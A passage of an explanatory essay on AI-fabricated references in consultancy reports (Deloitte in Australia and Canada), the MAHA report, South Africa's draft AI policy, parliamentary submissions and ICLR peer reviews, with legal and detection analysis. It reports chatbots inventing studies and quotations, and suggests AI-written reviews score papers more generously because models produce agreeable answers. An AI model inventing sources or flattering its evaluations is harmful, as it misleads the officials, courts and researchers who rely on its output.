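Australians on unemployment benefits have to attend appointments and look for work. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, software can suspend their payments if they don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says officials told the ombudsman in November 2024 that some benefit cancellations might have been unlawful. A month later the employment department hired Deloitte to check whether the rules in the software matched the law and official policy. The government's tender register originally valued the contract at about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

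Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it on 14 August. Eight days later a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four of its sources, in an enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has since released. The journalist's information came from Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. Rudge had noticed a book about Centrelink, the benefits agency, attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject seemed outside her field.

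Crawford confirmed that she had not written this book or a second one that the report attributed to her. Deloitte had cited the Centrelink book in six footnotes, each with its own page numbers. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and a real article by Terry Carney under a false title.

On 27 August the journalist wrote another article, about an invented quotation in Deloitte's report. Deloitte attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of Justice Davies's order in Amato v Commonwealth, the 2019 test case over "robodebt", an automated scheme that had demanded money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. The order has no such paragraphs. Deloitte also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave Amato the reference number of an unrelated migration case. Amato was probably the most relevant precedent for a review of automated welfare penalties,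 and a lawyer could have checked the quotation in minutes.

### How the errors got in

On 2 September, Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project. They asked the software to shorten a prepared summary of Amato. They also gave it their source list and draft citations, and asked it to complete and format them according to a style guide.

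Formatting had also produced the false title in Concord, but asking a model to "complete" references is more dangerous because it may make up a title or page number that is missing from both the draft citation and the source list. Two web addresses in the report's footnotes end in a repeated site name followed by "+2" or "+10", which resembles the labels ChatGPT adds to its search results. Somebody may therefore have used ChatGPT to find sources as well, though it could have run those searches while completing the references.

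The employment department had checked the footnotes before publication, but not whether the sources existed. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults, nine about broken links and three about page numbers, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released with other emails. The footnote numbers in the list match those in the final report, so the invented sources were probably already in the draft. The footnotes citing them contained no links, so an official checking links had no reason to examine them.

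After the journalist's enquiry, staff looked up the references one by one, and there were more than a dozen sources they could not find. Some of these may be real works with the wrong title. Staff flagged the wrong number for an ombudsman's report in three footnotes but missed the same mistake in two others. Looking up about 140 footnotes is tedious, and people get careless.

### A disclosure of the wrong tool

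Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September. Its new methodology section disclosed the use of a tool built on GPT-4o, which the department had approved for analysing the system's code after Deloitte gave it a written proposal covering the risks. Press coverage often treated this tool as the explanation for the false references. Deloitte had blamed the errors on publishing tasks, but the list of changes in its accompanying letter did not include a disclosure of those tasks. A reader of the corrected report could easily conclude that the approved tool had invented the books.

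Deloitte's account to the government also changed several times.

| Date in 2025 | Deloitte's account | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors were only in the footnotes and reference list | The summary of Amato in the main text was also wrong |
| 2 September | It had told the employment department what caused the errors | The department replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI |
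| 2 September | Staff had reviewed the AI output but missed some errors | On 14 October the chief executive admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" |

Deloitte (2025) made the October admission in a letter of apology. The firm also acknowledged that its staff had broken an internal policy on telling clients about AI, which is the kind of disclosure rule that courts are now writing for experts.

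### The refund

On 8 September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, demanded that Deloitte repay A$97,587.11, the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte paid, and the Finance Department gave the Senate the same figure, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was about 22% of the contract price.

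The payment schedule determined this amount, not an estimate of the harm. The final instalment depended on a report that met professional standards, so the department had a clear claim to it. The department would have had to argue separately for the rest while still using the work. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and that officials said in December they could seek more if Deloitte turned out to have breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

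### The health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to address its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province released the plan in May 2025. In November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that some of the research it cited did not exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies attributed to real researchers, some of whom had never worked together. An emeritus professor listed as a co-author of one article said it was entirely fabricated, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

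Deloitte Canada said that AI had not written the plan, and that staff had used it selectively "to support a small number of research citations". The firm said it would correct the citations without changing its findings. The phrase could mean that staff used AI to format references to studies they had read, or that they asked a chatbot for studies to support sentences already in the draft. The second would be much worse, because the chatbot would have supplied the evidence. A citation to a nonexistent study is hard to explain as a formatting error unless staff had been trying to cite a real one.

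The premier, Tony Wakeham, demanded accountability, and the province began to review the use of AI in government procurement. In August, Brake (2026) reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that a watchdog considered investigating Deloitte's use of AI beyond its powers. Brake had also obtained internal emails showing that Deloitte helped write the government's response to The Independent's original investigation.

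### Why outsiders had to find the errors

In Kohls, Concord and LeDoux, the opposing lawyers had a reason to look for errors and their clients paid them to do it. Commissioned advice has no opposing party, and once a government publishes a report, the client and the consultant both want the public to trust it. Rishniw pressed Deloitte hard for corrections and repayment, but only after the journalist's enquiry. She pointed out that the errors threatened the reputation of both organisations.

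The Australian report's findings also suited the people most likely to attack a consultancy's work on welfare. ACOSS, the national council of welfare organisations, had welcomed the review as confirmation that the penalty system was "fundamentally flawed", so it had little reason to search the footnotes for mistakes.

Consultants don't swear to their reports or face cross-examination on them, and often no individual signs them. The court's finding on Jeff Hancock's credibility may be raised against him in every future case, whereas press reports of the Deloitte partner's departure did not name the partner. *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the companion to Deloitte's main report, also disclaims any duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. A jobseeker who lost a payment because of bad advice in the report would probably struggle to sue.

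Errors in such reports are therefore found only if the client publishes the report and someone who can recognise them happens to read it. Rudge found the errors eight days after publication, compared with two weeks after filing in Kohls, but the department had already held the final report for almost six weeks. In Newfoundland the false citations stayed public for about six months. Governments also commission many reports that they never publish, and nobody knows how many of those contain invented sources.

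Freedom of information laws later compelled some of the disclosure that discovery compels in court. Without the released letters, the public would not know that the tools Deloitte blamed were different from the one disclosed. But these laws help only people who already suspect something, and the released documents contain no prompt logs.

### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintained that correcting the references did not affect its findings or recommendations, much as Hancock had stood by his claims in Kohls. The employment department agreed that the substance was intact. In *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a reposted Australian Financial Review article, Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations because the method behind them was so flawed and was not disclosed at first.

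The replacement references support Rudge on at least part of the report, because they look like sources that somebody found afterwards to fit the text. If the software had only garbled a title, the correction should lead back to the source the writer had used. Deloitte replaced all six citations of the Centrelink book with one chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on lessons from social security with her real article about the structure of the information commissioner's office. It introduced that article with "Cf", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by comparison.

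Carney's article raised a different problem. The journalist pointed out that it criticises rigid conditions on benefits, while Deloitte had cited it to support a recommendation to build the software in separate modules. Deloitte called the supposed conflict "misguided", because modular software would make it easier to add human review and handle complex cases individually. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but it doesn't depend on Carney's article, so the footnote made the recommendation look better researched than it was.

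The main finding, that the system needed strengthening to work as intended, is better supported, and the invented book about Centrelink doesn't undermine it. Deloitte based the finding on tests of the system and interviews as well as academic literature. The ombudsman separately investigated the same system and found that officials had failed to update it when the law changed. The department itself had identified cases in which the system departed from the law.

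The approved AI tool may deserve more scrutiny than the footnotes. Deloitte disclosed that it used the tool for "traceability and documentation gaps", and the review's central question was whether the coded rules could be traced to the law. If the tool missed a rule that had no legal basis, an outside reader couldn't find the error by searching a library catalogue. Readers would need to know how often the tool made such mistakes and how Deloitte's staff checked its output.

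Deloitte's defence is weaker in Newfoundland. According to Paoli, the plan based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on invented papers. A province deciding whether to pay nurses a retention bonus needs to know whether such bonuses have worked elsewhere and what they cost. If the study cited for this is invented, the conclusion has no support until somebody finds a real study that reaches it. Deloitte could settle the matter by publishing the claim each false citation supported and the evidence that now supports that claim.

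### What happened to the recommendations

The Australian department had started to act on the review before anyone outside had questioned it. On publication day, Secretary Natalie James said the department was treating the recommendations as a priority and that the urgent actions were under way (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review*, 2025). Neither Deloitte nor the department later withdrew any of the recommendations.

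A year later the department was preparing to restart some of the penalties it had paused. Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* set 26 October 2026 as the intended date for the first, if testing succeeded. Others would wait until early 2027, when officials would have more say in the decisions. The department also planned to compensate people whose payments it had cancelled unlawfully. Duggan, by then the department's secretary, reported progress against the ombudsman's recommendations but did not mention Deloitte, so it is hard to tell how much of this work depends on the Deloitte review. The department might have done most of it anyway.

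### New terms for consultants

Australia already had contract terms covering consultants' use of AI when Deloitte delivered its report. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327* describes optional model clauses, issued in March 2025, that require a consultant to get the buyer's approval to use AI, check the output and keep detailed records. Deloitte's contract was older than the clauses, but the parties amended it in June 2025 and could have added them then.

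The government has since made such terms harder to overlook. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, part of the government's AI plan, required consultants on the main federal panels to start declaring planned AI use by the end of 2025. The Department of Finance also changed its standard forms, so an agency asking for quotes must now either consent to AI use or refuse it. If it consents, the consultant may use only approved systems, and must check their output and keep records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes a further planned clause that would make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

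These terms might not have prevented the errors in the Deloitte report. The firm had asked for and received permission to use AI on the code, but the errors came from two small tasks at the end that nobody thought to mention. A consultant filling in a form about planned use could easily leave out a task like formatting footnotes. The rule on approved systems would be more useful afterwards because, like the permission rule in New South Wales, it would let the client prove a breach without showing that the work was bad.

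Agencies also have a reason to allow AI. In its July 2026 guide, the Finance Department says that excluding it could make projects slower and more expensive. The guide also recommends milestone payments, which is how the employment department got its refund. Agencies would have more leverage if they held back a larger final instalment until someone had checked the sources, though small consultancies might struggle to wait for the money.

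Very little public evidence shows whether consultants comply. The Department of Finance told the Senate it had learned of Deloitte's errors from the media. It then wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year to ask about Deloitte's work. By December 2025 it was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). According to a department briefing, three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the supplier code. But those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more. The welfare review cost less than a quarter of that, so they would not have included a breach in that work.

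Canada's federal government kept a separate C$1.1 million contract with Deloitte, and officials said all its contracts include conditions on AI use. In New Zealand, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, has alleged that AI wrote "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing, which counted some employees twice. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, adds that Deloitte had not offered a refund and had warned in the report's small print against relying on it for decisions. People also double-count staff without using AI, so the error is weak evidence that AI wrote the report. The small print may matter more to the council, because it could make a refund harder to claim whether or not AI wrote the text.

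## The MAHA report and AI-drafted submissions to public bodies

Deloitte's clients could demand corrections and, in Australia, a partial refund, but nobody has that power over a report that a government writes for itself. On 22 May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a group of US cabinet members and officials led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of why so many American children have chronic illnesses. The commission blamed factors including poor nutrition, environmental toxins, screen time and overmedication, and gave 522 footnotes. A strategy was due to follow in August.

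### Seven studies that nobody could find

NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, published a week after the assessment, reported that seven of its sources did not appear to exist. Two reporters had looked up the footnotes and contacted researchers named in them. One of the seven was a study of adolescents' mental health during the pandemic, supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes. Keyes had researched the subject but had not written that paper, and the issue of JAMA Pediatrics cited in the footnote contains no such article. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, said he had not written a paper attributed to him on the overprescription of steroids for asthma. When the reporters searched Google for its exact title, they found only the MAHA report.

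The reporters also asked whether the real studies the commission cited supported its claims. The commission had cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, said it had compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. Checking that the review existed would not have caught this problem. Mariana Figueiro said the commission had cited her work on screens as evidence about children's sleep, but her subjects were college students and the citation named the wrong journal.

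### What the traces show

Some web addresses in the footnotes contained "oaicite", a label that ChatGPT attaches to its sources and that can survive copying. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post analysis, calls this a definitive sign of AI use. The Post also counted at least 37 footnotes that appeared more than once and at least 21 dead links, though people make these errors without AI too. The commission's two citations of an article about school recess are more telling, because they name different authors, neither of whom wrote it. A careless person would probably repeat the same wrong name, but a language model could easily give a different one each time it was asked.

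A letter to Kennedy from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) lists the labels in footnotes 2 and 134, and five of the missing studies in footnotes 126, 371, 420, 521 and 522. None of those five footnotes contained a label. The labels therefore show that somebody copied material from ChatGPT into the report, but not that ChatGPT invented the studies. It probably did, since the false references combine real researchers with plausible titles, as references invented by chatbots usually do.

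Nobody outside the government knows who used ChatGPT, what they asked it, or whether it also drafted any of the text. Law360 reported that a health department spokesman did not answer questions about AI, and Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, said it was impossible to know definitively. The House Democrats asked for a list of AI tools and every prompt by 1 July 2025, but as the minority party they could not compel an answer.

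### Corrections that kept the conclusions

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the report's substance. That explanation may be partly true for the asthma reference, because Farber had published a similar paper in 2017 with different co-authors. It is harder to believe for an article on drug advertising whose first author does not seem to be a researcher in the field.

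NOTUS found that officials replaced all seven missing sources and changed at least 18 citations in total. They replaced one source with Farber's real paper, which covered one Medicaid plan in Texas between 2011 and 2015. He had already told the reporters that applying it to the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith". The commission did weaken the claim it cited the paper for, replacing an estimate that 25% to 40% of mild cases were overprescribed with "evidence of overprescription". For the claim about therapy, officials replaced McKenzie's review with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said it covered only adults.

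The House Democrats concluded that the commission had chosen its findings before looking for sources. That is a reasonable reading of the therapy claim, which officials kept while trying two sources that did not support it. Staff working through the night with reporters calling could also have produced this pattern, and both explanations could be true.

Officials had marked five earlier corrections in the footnotes. On 29 May they stopped marking changes and deleted the existing notes, so readers needed archived copies to see what had changed. Scientific journals normally publish a notice when they correct a paper, so that anyone who relied on the old version can find out.

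### South Africa withdraws a policy

South Africa's government responded much more firmly to problems in its own document, a draft national AI policy published for comment on 10 April 2026. On 24 April, a group called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft, and the next day the news site News24 reported that it contained invented references. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, saying its integrity and credibility were compromised, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb (2026) reports that a government notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal formal.

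At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft (about 9%) were fictitious, compared with a little over 1% of the MAHA footnotes. A draft open for comment is also easier to withdraw than a report that a president has already promoted, but the withdrawal still delayed South Africa by most of a year. The department first planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, and Whitehead (2026) reported in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that the date was slipping to March.

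The cause of the false references in South Africa's draft AI policy is less clear than the headlines suggested. Malatsi called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). A month later the department's director-general told Parliament that two suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. But she traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish (Moonstone, *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*). She would not confirm that the Chilean document contained the false references. If it did, the officials copied somebody else's false references, and a rule against drafting with AI would not have stopped them.

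A second department, Home Affairs, found apparently invented references in its white paper on immigration, which the cabinet had already approved. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department says somebody seems to have added the reference list afterwards, because the text cites none of it. The department withdrew the list and kept the policy. That defence is coherent, but it means the text never relied on the references, and any reader who took their number as a sign of research was misled. The department also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

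### False allegations under parliamentary privilege

Public bodies also receive AI-drafted evidence from outside. In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics sent two submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into the consulting industry, arguing for reforms that included breaking up the four largest accounting firms. One of the academics had started using Google Bard, a chatbot, that week, and it generated several case studies of misconduct that never happened. A joint committee of both houses ran the inquiry, though the press often described it as a Senate inquiry.

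The academics accused KPMG of complicity in wage theft at the 7-Eleven chain and of auditing the Commonwealth Bank during a scandal, though KPMG had never audited the bank. According to *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023), a trade press article, they also accused Deloitte of falsifying the accounts of Patisserie Valerie, a cake company that Grant Thornton audited. Deloitte called the episode disappointing, and two years later it had to correct false references of its own.

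The committee learned of the errors only after publication, when the accused firms objected. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck said committee staff had limited capacity to check submissions, and that the Senate's clerk said this one had "seemed plausible". The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023) reports that emeritus professor James Guthrie took responsibility and apologised, but stood by the group's recommendations. The committee accepted new versions of both submissions. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the originals as superseded and also lists the firms' replies.

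The firms could not sue for defamation because parliamentary privilege makes people immune from legal action over what they write in a submission. The immunity also covers distributing a submission once the committee has authorised its publication. This protection is useful because an employee who knows about misconduct at a large accounting firm might never tell Parliament if the firm could sue. But privilege also protects invented accusations, and it removes a risk that would otherwise have made the academics check.

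Parliament already has a better safeguard than weakening the privilege. The Parliament of Australia's *Making a submission to a committee inquiry* says a committee may show a submission to anyone criticised in it and let them respond. Doing this before publication would have exposed these errors within days. Committee staff could also have checked the claim about the bank, since listed companies name their auditors in their annual reports.

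### When an agency has to answer

A parliamentary committee can ignore a weak submission, but American agencies have less freedom to do so when they make rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and courts require it to respond to the significant ones. A comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if correct, would cast doubt on the rule, regardless of how many people make that point.

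A court can suspend a major rule because the agency failed to answer one objection adequately. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to explain whether its emission limits still made sense if some states dropped out. Commenters had raised that concern, and the majority found the agency's reply inadequate.

An invented study can make an unsupported comment look significant. Agencies may disregard speculation that has no stated factual basis, but a comment appears to have one if it claims that a proposed filter fails in cold weather, cites three engineering papers and includes a table. If the papers don't exist, the agency can answer the comment by saying so in one sentence. But its staff must first check, and after Ohio v. EPA, agency lawyers will not want them to assume the papers are fake.

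Generated comments also prevent officials from handling large volumes in the usual way, which is to group identical letters and answer them once. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal, more than half of all the comments submitted. Volunteers could not distinguish them from human writing. Weiss's comments were short opinions, but current models could give each comment its own technical argument, and the agency would have to work out which arguments were new.

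### Challenging the decision afterwards

If an agency relies on a false study, the people affected can ask a court to review the decision. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court said that a rule is arbitrary if, among other things, the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. But judges normally look only at the record the agency had when it decided. An opponent who later discovers that the study was fabricated may have to ask the agency to reopen the matter before going to court. Courts also disregard harmless errors, so a rule with one invented source and ten sound ones would probably survive.

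English courts ask a more direct question. In E v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a factual mistake can make a decision unlawful under four conditions:

- the decision-maker was mistaken about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on a point was available;
- the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable;
- the challenger was not responsible for the mistake;
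- the mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

An invented study fits the first three conditions quite well if the other side supplied it. The fourth would be hard to meet, especially if a planning inspector had also visited the site. A real study that somebody has misread fits less well, because experts can argue about what it means and the mistake is no longer uncontentious.

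Neither test would have helped a critic of the MAHA report, which changed nobody's legal rights and was probably not a decision a court could review. The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, requires federal agencies to have guidelines on the quality of the information they publish and lets affected people ask for corrections, but the agency that published the information handles both the request and any appeal. In Salt Institute v. Leavitt (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a right to sue over whether the information is correct. Reporters got citations in the MAHA report changed within hours, far faster than a request under the act would have.

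No court is known to have set aside an agency decision because it relied on expert evidence fabricated by AI. The closest cases involve invented legal authorities. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court cancelled a tax assessment partly because the official had relied on three judgments that did not exist, and it warned officials against trusting AI results without checking them. The official had also overlooked a supplier's reply, which was another reason for the cancellation.

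Two South African rulings from 2026 are also close parallels. In July a judge paused a municipality's disciplinary hearing, pending a full review, because its chairperson might have relied on invented authorities, according to Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*. In the other case, a labour commissioner cited a nonexistent judgment in a ruling that let six former Post Office workers pursue dismissal claims. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the court treated his ruling as a nullity because insolvency protections barred the claims. The ruling would therefore have failed even if its citations had been genuine.

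### Declaring AI use in planning appeals

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England and examines large infrastructure projects, tries to get the information earlier. In its September 2024 guidance, it asks anyone who uses AI to create or alter evidence to say which tool they used, what it produced or changed, and which sources it drew on. It also asks them to label the affected passages and any altered images, and to take responsibility for accuracy.

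The labels on images may prove to be the most valuable part. If a developer submits a picture of how a ten-storey block will look from a neighbour's garden, and an AI tool has thickened the trees in front of it, the inspector could easily give the picture more weight than it deserves. The inspector can start checking written evidence from its list of sources, but a citation check would not help with the picture.

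The guidance goes further than what English courts may soon require of experts, since Mrs Justice Joanna Smith expected that experts would have to name the tool only in exceptional cases. It applies to a homeowner appealing over a loft conversion as well as to an airport's consultants, and the homeowner is less likely to have read it. Inspectors have some means of dealing with invented evidence, because they can order a party to an appeal to pay costs wasted by its unreasonable behaviour. They still depend on people being honest about using AI, and the South African officials did not tell even their own department that they had used it.

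### Minutes to write, days to check

The time it takes to check a submission depends on how much of it matters. One example is a 20-page technical objection with 40 sources and a few calculations. All the times here are assumptions meant to be plausible for somebody who knows the field.

| Task | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the objection | Write a prompt, wait, skim the result | 15 minutes |
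| Existence check | 3 minutes for each source | 2 hours |
| Support check | 30 minutes for each source | 20 hours |
| Repeating the calculations | One specialist | 4 hours |

A full check takes 26 hours, about 100 times as long as generating the objection. If 200 objections arrive, their senders have spent 50 hours in total, and the agency needs 5,200 hours to check them, roughly a year's work for three people.

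No sensible agency would check everything. Suppose only five of the 40 sources could change the decision, and none of the calculations could. Checking that all 40 exist and reading those five takes four and a half hours, or 900 hours for the whole pile. That is still 18 times what the senders spent. A quicker screen is to look up ten sources at random, which takes half an hour. If four of the 40 are invented, the chance of finding at least one is

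1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

The agency could then return the objection and ask the sender to verify the rest. This would catch most of the worst submissions with modest effort, but it would not catch those that misuse real sources.

### Groups that could never afford an expert

Technical consultations favoured rich participants long before chatbots. A residents' group might have to pay £4,800 for a hydrologist to spend 40 hours reviewing a developer's flood assessment. Many groups instead write only that they are worried about flooding, and officials give this little weight because it contains no evidence. A language model can read the 300-page assessment in a few minutes and may notice that the developer used outdated rainfall figures. While discussing the false allegations, the Australian Senate's clerk also warned against dismissing AI-assisted submissions out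 of hand, because they can help people who lack the tools to take part.

The value of checking AI-assisted objections depends on what is at stake. Nobody seems to have measured how often they contain a valid point that officials would have missed. If the rate is one in 50, which is a guess, and each objection takes four and a half hours to check, the agency spends 225 hours to find one such point, or £11,250 at £50 an hour. That is a small sum if the point keeps 200 houses off a flood plain, but far too much for a dispute about a garden fence.

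The rainfall point is also much easier to check than the calculation assumes. The residents are pointing to a page in the developer's own document, so an official can compare the date there with the current figures. This doesn't require the residents to be hydrologists or the official to trust them. An objection that brings in 40 outside studies requires far more trust. Public bodies could encourage objections like the residents' by asking people to identify the page they dispute and say what is wrong with it.

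Developers have the same software and more money to spend on it. They can answer every objection at length, and an official short of time may not notice which answers are good. AI will probably narrow the gap between a residents' group and a developer when the group has found a real mistake, and widen it when the outcome depends on how much each side submits.

Agencies could ask people who cite outside studies to attach a copy of the relevant page. This takes a minute or two for someone who has read the study, but if a chatbot invented the study, the person would have to forge the page. The main difficulty is that many journals charge for access. A group without a subscription could attach the free abstract instead, and the official would then know how much of the study the group had been able to read.

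## Peer review at the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML

A public agency has to check an AI-drafted objection with its own staff, but scientific editors rely on outside reviewers. An editor usually can't tell whether a paper's method is sound, so several specialists each report on its strengths and faults and say whether it should be published. These reports are expert evidence too, although reviewers swear no oath, are usually unpaid and rarely have to give their names. Authors can often answer the criticisms in writing, but they can't question reviewers about who drafted the reports.

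In machine learning, conferences do much of the publishing that journals do in other sciences. The best known are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where an accepted paper can lead directly to a job offer. Senior researchers called area chairs act as editors and rely heavily on the reviewers' reports and scores.

### More papers than careful readers

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Sharon Goldman's Fortune article *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (2026). ICLR received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and 19,490 for 2026. The 2026 papers received 75,800 reviews, according to the Nature news article *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). If a careful review takes three hours, the conference needed more than 100 years of full-time work within weeks.

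Conferences have responded by requiring authors to review papers. Every paper submitted to ICML must have a qualified author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", and the organisers may reject the papers of anyone who neglects the duty. This produces enough reviewers, though some of them presumably do not want to review.

Human reviewing was already uneven before ChatGPT. In 2014 NeurIPS gave some papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment and adds that authors at a 2023 language-processing conference flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor. AI-written reviews therefore have to be compared with fairly unreliable human ones.

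### Estimating a share without judging any one review

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) produced the main early estimate of AI use in peer review, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They relied on language models' overuse of certain words and did not try to decide who had written any particular review. "Commendable" became about 10 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR 2024 review as before, and "meticulous" about 35 times.

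A simplified version of the method needs only one word. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word appears in 0.1% of human sentences, in 2% of AI sentences, and in 0.29% of the sentences in this year's reviews. If α is the share of AI sentences, then

0.1 × (1 − α) + 2 × α = 0.29

and α is 10%. But people would still have written about 31% of the sentences that contain the word, so the word alone would be terrible evidence against a particular reviewer.

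Liang's team used every non-technical adjective instead of one word. They took reviews from before ChatGPT as samples of human writing, and had a language model review papers to get samples of AI writing. From these they estimated P(x), the probability of the adjectives in sentence x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), the probability if a model did. They then chose the α that makes the real reviews most probable, which means maximising

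Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

over all the sentences xᵢ. When they tested this on mixtures whose true share they knew, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

The estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the 2024 reviews. It was 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. Reviews for Nature family journals showed no significant rise. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in those whose writers reported low confidence. Hurried or unsure reviewers may turn to ChatGPT, but these correlations don't establish the cause.

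The method separates proofreading from heavier use reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the opinions in a review are the reviewer's or the model's. Liang's team reduced human reviews to outlines and had a model expand them again, and the method classified the results as AI text. A reviewer who studied the paper, wrote down ten criticisms and asked ChatGPT to turn them into paragraphs would therefore look much like one who had ChatGPT write the whole review without reading the paper.

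### Pangram's count of ICLR reviews

In November 2025 the AI researcher Graham Neubig suspected that a model had written some of the reviews he received. They were wordy and full of bullet points, with requests for analyses that reviewers in his field don't normally want. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the whole conference for AI-written text, and Pangram Labs, a New York company that sells AI-text detectors, replied the next day.

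Pangram downloaded all of ICLR's papers and reviews, which are public, and ran the reviews through EditLens, a new detector that sorts text into five grades from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that EditLens graded 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram counted whole reviews, while Liang's team estimated a share of sentences, so the difference between 21% and Liang's 10.6% does not show that AI use at ICLR doubled.

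Pangram also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated. This is decent evidence that the 21% does not consist mainly of ordinary human writing. It is weaker evidence about reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot then heavily polished, since the 2022 set would have included few or none of these. Some of the 15,899 could be reviews of this kind.

The company also had a commercial interest in the result. It was privately testing EditLens with customers at the time, and Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. That interest doesn't make the count wrong, and because the reviews are public, anyone can repeat the count with a different detector.

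Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that fully AI-generated reviews gave papers an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human reviews. Emi argues that the averages would match if reviewers used AI only for wording, so reviewers must also be letting it judge the papers. This is plausible because models tend to produce agreeable answers. But the argument assumes that similar reviewers wrote both sets of reviews, and that they reviewed similar papers. Inexperienced reviewers, for example, might be both more generous and more likely to use a chatbot.

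The gap in scores is also small. If one of a paper's four reviewers is 0.3 points too generous, the average rises by less than 0.1. The loss of independence could be more serious. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and spread at random, about one paper in five has at least two of them (1 − 0.79⁴ − 4 × 0.21 × 0.79³ ≈ 0.20). An area chair who sees two reviewers make the same criticism will take it more seriously, even if both got it from the same model. Liang's team found a hint of this loss of independence in the 2024 reviews, where those most similar to the others on the same paper tended to contain more AI text.

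### How ICLR responded

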